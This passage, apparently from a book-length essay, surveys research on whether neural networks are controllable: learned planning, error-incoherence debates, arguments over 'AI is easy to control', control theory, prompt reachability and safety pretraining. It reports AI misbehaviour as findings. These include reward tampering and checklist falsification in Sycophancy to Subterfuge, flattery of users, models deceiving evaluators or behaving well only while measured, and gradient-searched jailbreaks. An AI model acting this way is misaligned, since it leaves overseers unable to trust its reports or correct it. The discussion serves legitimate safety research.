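Such an aim would be more concerning in a network that can plan, because planning lets a system find a new route when the usual one fails. Researchers have found planning in several networks that nobody programmed to search.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Some groups of the network's activations form maps of the board, each associated with a direction. A high value on a square means that a box there will later move in that direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which allows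 a different path to take over.

Erasing the stored values in the 59 maps that held the plan reduced the rate of solved puzzles by about 58%, while erasing them in 37 other maps reduced it by about 11%. The researchers also improved the planning by multiplying the connections that extend paths by 1.4. This let the network solve a 40 by 40 board, though it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. So learned planning doesn't have to be an obstacle to control, at least in a small network that researchers understand.

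Chess networks also represent future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the search program that normally accompanies it. On selected puzzles, a simple classifier could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

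However, planning does not always determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move that each layer of the same network would have chosen. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final layer did not; the network solved another 23,601. Its look-ahead still worked in the failed puzzles, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

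Nobody specified that preference for safety, and in these positions it goes against the training target, which would put almost all its weight on the winning move. The preference presumably survived because it usually helps. If it lowers the loss by 0.1 in 95 of 100 positions and raises it by 1 in the other five, the average loss still falls by 0.045. Gradient descent will keep the preference unless the network learns to recognise the exceptions. This is a real example of an unwanted tendency that training failed to remove, although nothing suggests that it protects itself.

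In language models, the evidence is for much shorter plans. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the two smallest always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

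Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before writing a line that ended with it, and that changing this representation changed the line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication in open models. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the previous line, but the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had.

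Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models acquire separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks. The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the result is weak evidence of how far ahead those can plan. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may favour planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, the software supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

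### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is consistent in this way. They asked models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the typical answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 is right on average, so its error is all variance. If it alternates between 10 and 14, each part is 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error error-incoherence, which for these three models is 0, 1 and 0.5. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version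 that compares probabilities.)

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

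The results for model size were mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the minimum of a simple function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably.

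Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. In the last example, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 4 to 1 but leaves the squared bias at 4, so variance's share of the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging isn't an option for someone who can run a test only once, or for an agent whose actions are irreversible.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond their measurements, because most of their tasks have correct answers that match what the developers wanted, so a wrong goal had little chance to appear. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if the training objective itself were wrong, as in reward hacking.

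The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that a model can be highly "incoherent" by this measure and still rarely make mistakes. If its variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all of its small error comes from variance, but that proportion does not show whether the model could pursue a goal competently. A member of the research team replied that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

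Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, and RobertM also disagreed about whether measuring bias would reveal a model that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein argued that it would, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true if the measurements include that outcome. RobertM argued that a deceptive model would behave well for as long as anybody was measuring it, so its bias would be small too.

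*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different problem with the finding about reasoning length. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the questions would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

The most damaging criticism concerns the formula. Graham and colleagues showed that when a model's most common answer is correct, the multiple-choice version counts nearly all of its error as variance. A model that chooses the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that chooses the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once scores 0.125. Over a whole test, the score is roughly:

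answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ wrong answers

Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and on each of the other five it is right eight times and wrong twice. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so its incoherence score is 10/60, or about 0.17. A larger model is wrong once on each of six questions and always right on the other four. It departs from its usual answer only 6 times, but it is also wrong 6 times, so its score is 6/6, or 1. An apparent rise in incoherence can therefore come from higher accuracy alone.

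Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions using four other measures, such as how often two answers to a question disagree. On all four, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest in each of the three families they examined. The claim that larger models sometimes become less coherent is therefore much weaker than it first appeared.

Their own experiments used 175 questions chosen so that a consistent model would have no good reason to contradict itself. They asked each question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Leading chat models took the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code took about 2.4. When asked who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible kinds of answer.

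It is unclear whether emergent misalignment produces an emergent goal. The model trained on insecure code sometimes claimed to seek power and at other times said it followed the rules. Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics had also fallen from 94% to 78%, so general damage to the model's abilities may explain some of the contradictions. Models like this can still do harm, but Graham and colleagues doubt that they are good stand-ins for an AI system that consistently pursues a goal of its own.

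## Full access, exact copies and repeatable trials

When rabbits multiplied on Macquarie Island, ecologists could not agree how much of the damage to blame on the removal of the island's cats, because they had no second copy of the island with the cats still on it. A developer who suspects that a round of training caused a fault in a neural network can load the copy saved beforehand, leave that training out, and compare the results. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope relied on differences like this one in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", where they argued that AI systems, even superhuman ones, will remain much easier to control than people, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The essay compares AI only with people, but most of the differences it names also apply to ecosystems and economies.

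### What a developer can do and a central bank cannot

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay that Steinhardt hosted on his blog earlier that year, Belrose compared training a network with raising a child. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the neurons, and scanners pick up only coarse signs of activity, such as blood flow. Parents therefore have to influence a child from outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. A network's developer, by contrast, can read or overwrite any of its weights and activations, because they are numbers in a computer's memory.

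The developer can also find out how each weight affects the loss. With a network of 7 billion weights, someone who could only run it and look at the loss would have to nudge the weights one at a time, which would take about 7 billion runs. The backward pass described earlier finds all the slopes with about as much computation as two more runs. A central bank can't use even the slow method, because it has only one economy and can't run the same year twice.

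Copies make experiments much cleaner. Betley and colleagues trained identical copies of one model on the same insecure answers and changed only the users' requests, so they could show that the requests mattered. Duranton and Turner had to use the routes of nineteenth-century expeditions to approximate such a comparison for roads.

A developer can restore a saved network exactly, but retraining it from a new seed does not reproduce it exactly. Fine-tuning, steering and testing are cheap to repeat, but pretraining, where a model acquires most of its abilities, is much less so.

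### Learning from failed attempts

Most of Steinhardt's examples stop after a single attempt. A commenter on his post objected that if people want badly enough to control a system, they should learn something from each failure that helps them do better next time.

A manager who has seen how much resistance weakens a push can compensate by pushing harder, as long as the resistance stays the same. In the earlier example of feedback, a push of 10 units achieved only 2, so the manager can push with 50 next time to get the full 10.

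The second push works only if the system responds as it did to the first. Households that have seen one tax rebate may react differently to the next, and bacteria that survived one course of antibiotics are harder to kill with another. A network restored to its saved state carries no trace of the earlier attempt. Belrose and Pope point out that, in experiments generally, resetting a network stops it from adapting to the experimenter, whereas psychologists can't reset their subjects. This is the best reason to expect networks to be more manageable than the systems Steinhardt compares them with, because the developer can learn from each trial without the network adapting to it.

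It applies less well to the deployed system, because users remember which tricks worked and published accounts of old tests can end up in the training text of later models.

Repeated trials can also mislead the developer. If a test passes one faulty model in 20 by luck, and a developer tries 20 faulty versions and keeps any that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer is then optimising by hand for the test result, which is only a proxy for a sound model. A second test that played no part in the choice would catch most of the faulty versions that passed the first.

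Belrose agrees with Steinhardt that it is nearly impossible to get a complex system exactly right on the first try. She infers that developers need quick feedback, and she opposes a pause in AI development partly because researchers would have to test their ideas on old models. She also thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe comes from sudden jumps in ability, which would leave little time to notice and correct a fault. So her optimism depends on each system being only modestly more capable than the last. It also depends on early failures being survivable. They clearly are when a chatbot flatters its users, but this is less obvious when an agent takes actions that cannot be undone.

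### Access without understanding

Belrose calls neural networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people should stop using these terms because different fields use them differently. He proposed replacing them with two statements that both sides could accept. The first is that a developer can view every weight and activation in a neural network and run gradient descent on the whole network, but nobody can do this even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", it might take decades of work to explain why satisfactorily. By contrast, airplane designers can usually work out quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, and programmers can often explain an odd behaviour of Linux within minutes. Byrnes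 didn't think either statement was enough to justify optimism or pessimism.

Another critic objected that having the weights is a long way from understanding them. Pope replied that his argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability (the study of how networks work inside). He and Belrose meant that an optimiser controls a system better with access to its weights, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

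This seems correct about training, since developers trained language models to follow instructions before anyone could explain how the models did so. But the answer also narrows the claim, because gradient descent needs a number to reduce, so somebody has to be able to score the results. Scoring is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't, but not for advice that will turn out well or badly in ten years. The optimiser's advantage is therefore smallest in cases like the advice, where understanding how the model reached its answer would help most because it is the natural substitute for a score.

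### What the loss leaves out

In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Mikhail Samin accepts that gradient descent will find networks with a low loss. But he doesn't expect anyone to write a loss that represents what people value, and he argues that a capable system could score well while having any of a wide range of goals. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin is a small example of this.

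Belrose and Pope argued that the score need not be perfect. They reasoned that children learn their society's values within a few years, so values cannot be very complicated, and that a network should learn them before it becomes dangerous. Samin replied that a system can know what people want without being motivated to do it. Pope said that a similar objection was based on a misreading of the essay, which was about how easily training can build values into a network's decisions, not whether the network knows them. The disagreement is partly empirical, and the experiments on narrow fine-tuning don't clearly favour either side, because good behaviour was easy both to disturb and to restore.

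The other argument comes from biology. Belrose observes that the brain's reward system reliably produces empathy, parental feeling and a desire for revenge, using signals simple enough for genes to encode. Developers already train models with far more sophisticated signals. Byrnes replies that nobody knows what the brain's reward signals are, so their simplicity does not help. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers record what adults prefer, not the innate drives that shaped those adults.

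Tests may not resemble real use. Samin points out that being able to run experiments does not mean that every problem will show up in one, and that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a simulation. Tests can also miss a fault because it is rare. Suppose a developer tries a million conversations and finds no dangerous answer. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, so a billion real conversations could contain about 3,000 dangerous answers. That calculation assumes that the test conversations were drawn from the same mix as the real ones. If one trigger word causes the fault, as in some of Betley and colleagues' models, and the word never appears in the tests, the million clean results provide almost no evidence about the fault.

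Byrnes mainly objected that the essay assumes future AI will be trained like current language models. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain, with weights that change as it thinks. Reading something new would then change the AI, so earlier experiments would describe a system that no longer exists. Controlling its inputs would also be less effective, because it could learn by thinking alone, as a person can work out something important about physics without any new information.

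Belrose answered that developers could include the learning in the experiment by letting the system learn in several environments and seeing what it becomes. Another commenter added that someone who had studied a person for a year, with the power to reset their memory, would still predict them quite well after the person read one newspaper. Byrnes thought the relevant comparison was years of learning on the job. Each view seems right for its own time scale. Developers could still use resets to repeat a year of simulated learning, but they would have to know what the real year would contain, which is the same problem of making the test resemble the use.

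### Requisite variety

Control theory has more exact ways to describe what access to a system does and doesn't provide. One is the law of requisite variety, published in 1956 by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to this law, the number of responses available to a controller limits what it can achieve.

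Suppose the wind pushes a boat off course by some whole number of metres from 0 to 15, and the helmsman can correct by 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres. However well he chooses, at least four different errors remain, for example 0, 4, 8 and 12. Any single correction leaves the 16 displacements at 16 different places, so a given final place can occur at most once for each correction, or four times in all. Fitting 16 displacements into places that hold four each takes at least four places. Measured in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, the law is:

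remaining variety ≥ disturbance variety − response variety

Here that is 4 bits minus 2 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

A central bank choosing among 64 interest rates has 6 bits of response at each decision. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits of possible settings, so by this count its developers have more than enough responses.

However, the law gives only a minimum, and the controller can reach it only by knowing which disturbance has occurred and which response suits it. If the helmsman can tell only whether the boat is more or less than 8 metres off, he has reason to make at most two different corrections, and at least eight errors remain. More precisely, then, the objection about understanding is that access to the weights gives a developer ways to respond, but a developer who can't tell two faults apart has to treat them alike.

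Ashby's law also requires that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. This is true of boats but not of refusals, because a model can handle thousands of harmful requests with the same refusal. The law therefore doesn't imply that a developer needs a separate safeguard for every possible harmful request.

### Which parts someone has to control

In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási asked how many parts of a network someone must control directly to control all of it. They used "network" to mean any set of linked parts, such as genes that switch each other on or people who influence each other, and assumed that each part responds in proportion to its inputs.

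The answer depends on the pattern of links. In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, controlling A is enough, because a suitable sequence of signals can put all three into any desired state. If A affects both B and C directly, B and C receive the same signal, so nobody can set them to unrelated values through A alone. One of them needs a second input. In general, each part can steer only one of the parts it affects independently, and the rule is:

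inputs needed = number of parts − largest number of parts that others can steer independently

The chain needs 3 − 2 = 1 input, and the fork needs 3 − 1 = 2. If the subtraction gives zero, one input is still necessary. Liu and colleagues calculated that full control of some gene networks would require inputs to about 80% of the genes, while a few people could in principle control some social networks.

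Critics objected to both the assumptions and the goal. Noah Cowan and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that real parts usually have dynamics of their own, which can remove the need for extra inputs. Suppose B keeps its value from one moment to the next and C loses half of it. If A sends 2 and then −1, B ends at 2 − 1 = 1 and C ends at 1 − 1 = 0, so one input has set them to different values. Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert noted that biologists turn skin cells into stem cells by activating about four genes, far fewer than 80%. The two figures are compatible because full control means being able to reach every possible state, whereas the biologists wanted only one, which cells already settle into naturally. Later, Jie Sun and Adilson Motter showed that even when a few inputs are enough in theory, computing signals that work can fail in practice until the number of inputs is larger.

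These questions are easy to answer for the weights of a neural network. A developer can set every weight directly to any value in one step, without a theory of how the parts pass signals along. By this standard, a neural network is as controllable as a system can be.

The theory assumes that someone knows which state they want. A person who can turn every dial on a combination lock to any number may still be unable to open it because they don't know the combination. Gradient descent puts a developer in a much better position, as if each dial showed which way to turn. But the person can tell when the lock has opened. No one can write down which settings of 7 billion weights make a model honest, and a developer who found one might not be able to tell it from a setting that makes the model seem honest in tests.

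### What a prompt can make a model do

Most people who use a language model can't change its weights, so they can control it only through the prompt. Control theorists call an output reachable if some input produces it from a given starting point. A system is controllable over a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting point, which is a much stronger condition.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested reachability for single tokens. For passages of Wikipedia text, they looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. With three models of 7 to 40 billion weights, they succeeded at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that had been most likely without the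 prompt. Some tokens that had been among the least likely became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists, the true figures may be higher.

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. An output is out of reach if:

part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output > number of prompt tokens × limit per token

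If the first quantity is 10 and the limit per token is 3, a prompt of three tokens cannot be enough. Four tokens might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that a longer prompt shrinks the set of outputs the theorem rules out.

Results like these don't show who benefits from the control. Belrose and Pope say that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse, are no evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling it. This is fair if the question is whether anybody can steer the model. But control here also means keeping a system at an intended behaviour, and a developer hasn't done that if a stranger can redirect the model with ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts with the same kind of gradient-guided search that other researchers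 have used to find jailbreaks.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about prompting. It examined control over measurable properties of the output of language models and image generators, such as the length of a text or the number of cars in a picture. It found that models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied greatly with the model, the task and the experimental setting.

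Their method uses sampling to estimate which outputs are reachable. Suppose the outputs fall into ten categories, and the researchers want to be 95% sure of seeing every category that at least 5% of prompts produce. After 104 prompts, the chance of missing a given category of this kind is at most 0.95 to the power of 104, or about 0.5%. With ten such categories, the chance of missing at least one is at most about 5%. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, so the method can be used on any commercial product.

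Much of the contrast with the 97% figure probably comes from the two groups' different tests. Bhargava and colleagues searched for any prompt that worked, however strange it looked, and it had to work for only one passage. Cheng and colleagues drew prompts from a chosen distribution and required the same outputs to be reachable from all the starting points. An output that only one prompt in a million produces counts as reachable in Bhargava's test but is negligible in Cheng's. Cheng's test is closer to the position of an ordinary user, while Bhargava's is closer to that of an attacker with time and computing power.

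There are also limits that no search can overcome. If a model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt produces one output, so there can't be more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs. The reasoning is close to Ashby's, in that the variety of outputs can't exceed the variety of inputs.

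*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extended this to prompts made of arbitrary numbers instead of words. The number of distinguishable prompts is still limited, because a computer rounds its numbers and can't distinguish two that are very close. Suppose each prompt position holds two numbers, the model can distinguish ten values of each, and its vocabulary has ten tokens. One position then allows 100 distinguishable prompts, which is enough for every two-token output but at most a tenth of three-token outputs and a hundredth of four-token outputs. Two positions allow 10,000, enough for every four-token output, so the output length that a prompt can fully control grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The paper's formula came within a factor of ten of what real models achieved. It also helps to explain why models copy text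 almost perfectly up to a certain length and then fail abruptly.

This limit matters less for safety than it might seem, because nobody needs a model that can produce every long string of tokens. A developer who wants a polite refusal will accept any of a huge number of wordings.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that for some sets of questions, any transformer with fixed weights has a set of answers that no single prompt can make it give accurately. The proof constructs two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the shared prompt gets longer, so the model can't answer both correctly if the answers should differ. But if the answers have a maximum length and no question is the beginning of another, a suitably built transformer can give any set of answers with the right prompt. The first result doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning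 changes the weights.

### Unpredictable weather and treatable brains

A system can be hard to control without being hard to predict, and vice versa, though Steinhardt often treats these as one difficulty. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it, and a gambler can limit losses by betting less, even without knowing which card comes next.

An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, asked 14 experts on complex systems whether the brain might be as uncontrollable as the weather. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin proposed predicting the weather by computer in order to control it. Scientists learned to forecast the weather but not to control it. In 1947 an American team dropped 80 kilograms of dry ice into a hurricane that was heading out to sea. The hurricane turned by 130 degrees and struck Georgia. Later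 evidence suggested that it had begun to turn before the drop, but nobody could rerun the hurricane without the dry ice to check.

Conversely, a system can be hard to predict but controllable. One of the experts gave the example of the equations in which Edward Lorenz found chaos. Pushing the system's state around is difficult, but a person can instead change the fixed quantities that govern how the state moves, such as the one representing how strongly the air is heated from below. The system is chaotic at Lorenz's usual value of 28 for this quantity, but at 10, almost every starting point leads to one of two steady states.

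Neural networks allow both kinds of intervention. Prompting and steering act on the activations, which are the network's current state, while training acts on the weights, which determine how one set of activations leads to the next. Nobody can forecast the final value of a particular weight, yet developers routinely bring the loss close to their target. But they can forecast the loss and still not know how to remove a particular behavior.

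Several of the experts thought the brain would be easier to control than the weather because it regulates itself through feedback. If a disease has broken one regulating mechanism, a doctor can repair it and let it resume regulating the brain. One expert warned, however, that a single molecule may take part in several such mechanisms, so repairing one could damage another. Doctors can also use electrical stimulation to reduce tremor, seizures and depression, even though nobody can control the brain's activity in detail.

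Another expert explained the difficulty by comparing a brain to a magnet. A magnetic field acts on all the parts of a magnet in the same way, so one simple input controls its overall state. Controlling even a simple model of a brain like this would take a complicated combination of inputs that excites some cells and inhibits others, and experimenters have no tools that can deliver it. In an artificial network, a steering vector is such a combination, and adding one takes a few lines of code. Researchers still have to find the right vector and check what else it changes, but they can do both on a copy of the network.

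## What the comparison recommends and how the advice has fared

Steinhardt ended his 2023 essay with six recommendations. Developers should make a model safe from the start of its training, begin with accurate oversight instead of improving it gradually, deploy a variety of models, train models to have limited aims, avoid positive feedback, and consider not building some systems. He accepted that engineers already use variety and guard against runaway feedback, but thought the other four ideas were uncommon in traditional engineering. The distinction matters because standard engineering advice can succeed even if a neural network is nothing like an ecosystem.

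### Safety from the start of training

John Gall claimed in *The Systems Bible* that every complex system that works has grown from a simple one that worked. Steinhardt concluded that if pretraining produces a model with unsafe goals, developers should not expect fine-tuning to solve the problem. He wanted pretraining itself to teach a model to accept being shut down and to flag its own potentially bad actions. He also thought it might be safer to wait until fine-tuning to teach a model to use tools and act in the world.

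Gall's claim is about growth in size, but developers usually train a large model from random weights instead of enlarging a small one. The experiments therefore test a slightly different claim, that a safety measure works better early in a model's training than late.

Steinhardt cited an early experiment from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models with only 124 million weights to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information and follow a style guide for code. An automatic scorer judged each sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model could then learn from bad text without treating it as an example to follow, and in tests the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker. The models produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information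 per 1,000 characters when the markers were present throughout pretraining, about 1.8 when they were added halfway through, and about 2.3 when they were added only for the last tenth. However, starting earlier also meant more feedback in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used models with 1.7 billion weights. After pretraining, they taught every model to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. Before the mathematics, all the models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the tests. Afterwards, their behaviour depended on what they had seen in pretraining:

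| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe passages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | 8.4% |

The warning tags are markers scattered through harmful passages. When the finished model writes, software looks one token ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to a tag. A model first trained on the tags during fine-tuning answered about 30% of the harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model trained on them earlier. This is weaker evidence for starting early than it seems, because the second model was apparently also trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and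 lessons, which brought the rate down to 20% without any tags.

Keeping only the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Filtering seems to work better for keeping specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The models substantially resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood, and the filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The models could still use facts about the subject if a prompt supplied them.

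O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the two results differ because one concerns knowledge and the other concerns tendencies. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, and a model that never reads those documents is unlikely to work the facts out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special information, so removing examples of such behavior doesn't remove the ability.

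Adding text can change tendencies, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also used models with 6.9 billion weights, and asked each to choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, shutdown and similar risks. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this model may have had no firm tendency either way. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced the rate to 31%, while adding documents in which AI systems behaved well, about 1% of the total, reduced it to 9%. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added documents. The added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

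Some of the same results count against starting at the very beginning. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in a short final stage before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model scored 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they used ten times as many documents throughout. They also pretrained a model on extra stories of AI systems misbehaving, which started out worse than the ordinary model but was less misaligned after fine-tuning.

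In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly on models with 1.7 billion weights. They introduced the rewritten passages and refusals at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary methods of generating text, the models that received this material after 20% or 60% were often the most robust. Introducing it at the start generally worked best when the software used warning tags to choose among continuations. The researchers suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned basic language. But none of their models began with unfiltered text, so the experiment can't show how much worse that would be.

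Training before fine-tuning can also be easy to override. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 110 billion weights an extra stage of training between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one experiment, the largest model read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of egalitarian rules instead of maximising profit. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. With 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

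Developers already combine early and late measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining text, followed by separate safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls filtering the most common safety method in pretraining and proposes regularly inserting reflections on safety into the text instead.

Overall, the experiments support acting before fine-tuning but not necessarily from the first step, and they give no reason to be less careful later. Engineers would have advised much the same, because changes to a design get more expensive as a project advances. Under ordinary quality control, all the bad material would also have been removed, which turned out to be wrong for refusals. The comparison with complex systems did not predict this either. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2023 against removing undesirable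 text from the training data, but they based this on earlier machine-learning research.

### Accurate oversight first

Steinhardt's second recommendation is to make oversight accurate from the start of training. He drew it from antibiotics, where too low a dose leaves survivors that can evolve resistance. He argued that a model trained by error-prone evaluators could learn to fool them, then become better at deception as the evaluators improved. If oversight were accurate from the start, successful deception would require a large change in behaviour, which training is unlikely to produce.

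For example, suppose an evaluator catches any deception below a certain level of skill. If that level rises slowly from 1 to 10, a model with a skill of 2 is rewarded for deception at first, and each rise rewards a little more skill. If the level starts at 10, a model with a skill of 2 gets no more reward than one with a skill of 1, so training does not favor the greater skill.

No published experiment appears to have compared these two schedules, although the test would be simple in principle. Researchers would train two copies of a model, one with accurate evaluators throughout and one with evaluators that gradually improve, and then compare how often each copy deceives the same final evaluators.

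The nearest evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with scores it could exploit, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, whereas a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. Training the model afterwards not to exploit the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. This fits Steinhardt's worry that small exploits prepare a model for larger ones. But it doesn't show how much accurate early oversight would have helped, because the researchers didn't vary when oversight became accurate.

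A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that nobody can oversee a model well when it is much more capable than its overseers. If so, the recommendation can only delay the problem. The medical analogy is also limited, because an infection ends once all the bacteria are dead, but a network that has never learned to deceive can still learn to if oversight gets worse.

Steinhardt recommends spending more on evaluation at the beginning, whereas engineers often start with cheap, rough tests and save the expensive ones for a product that is nearly finished. Of his six recommendations, this one differs most from ordinary practice and has the least direct evidence.

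### Variety among models

A farmer who plants only one variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. Steinhardt saw a similar danger in running many products on copies of one model, or on versions fine-tuned from it. He also hoped that different models could check one another, so that if one acquired an unwanted goal, others without that goal might stop it.

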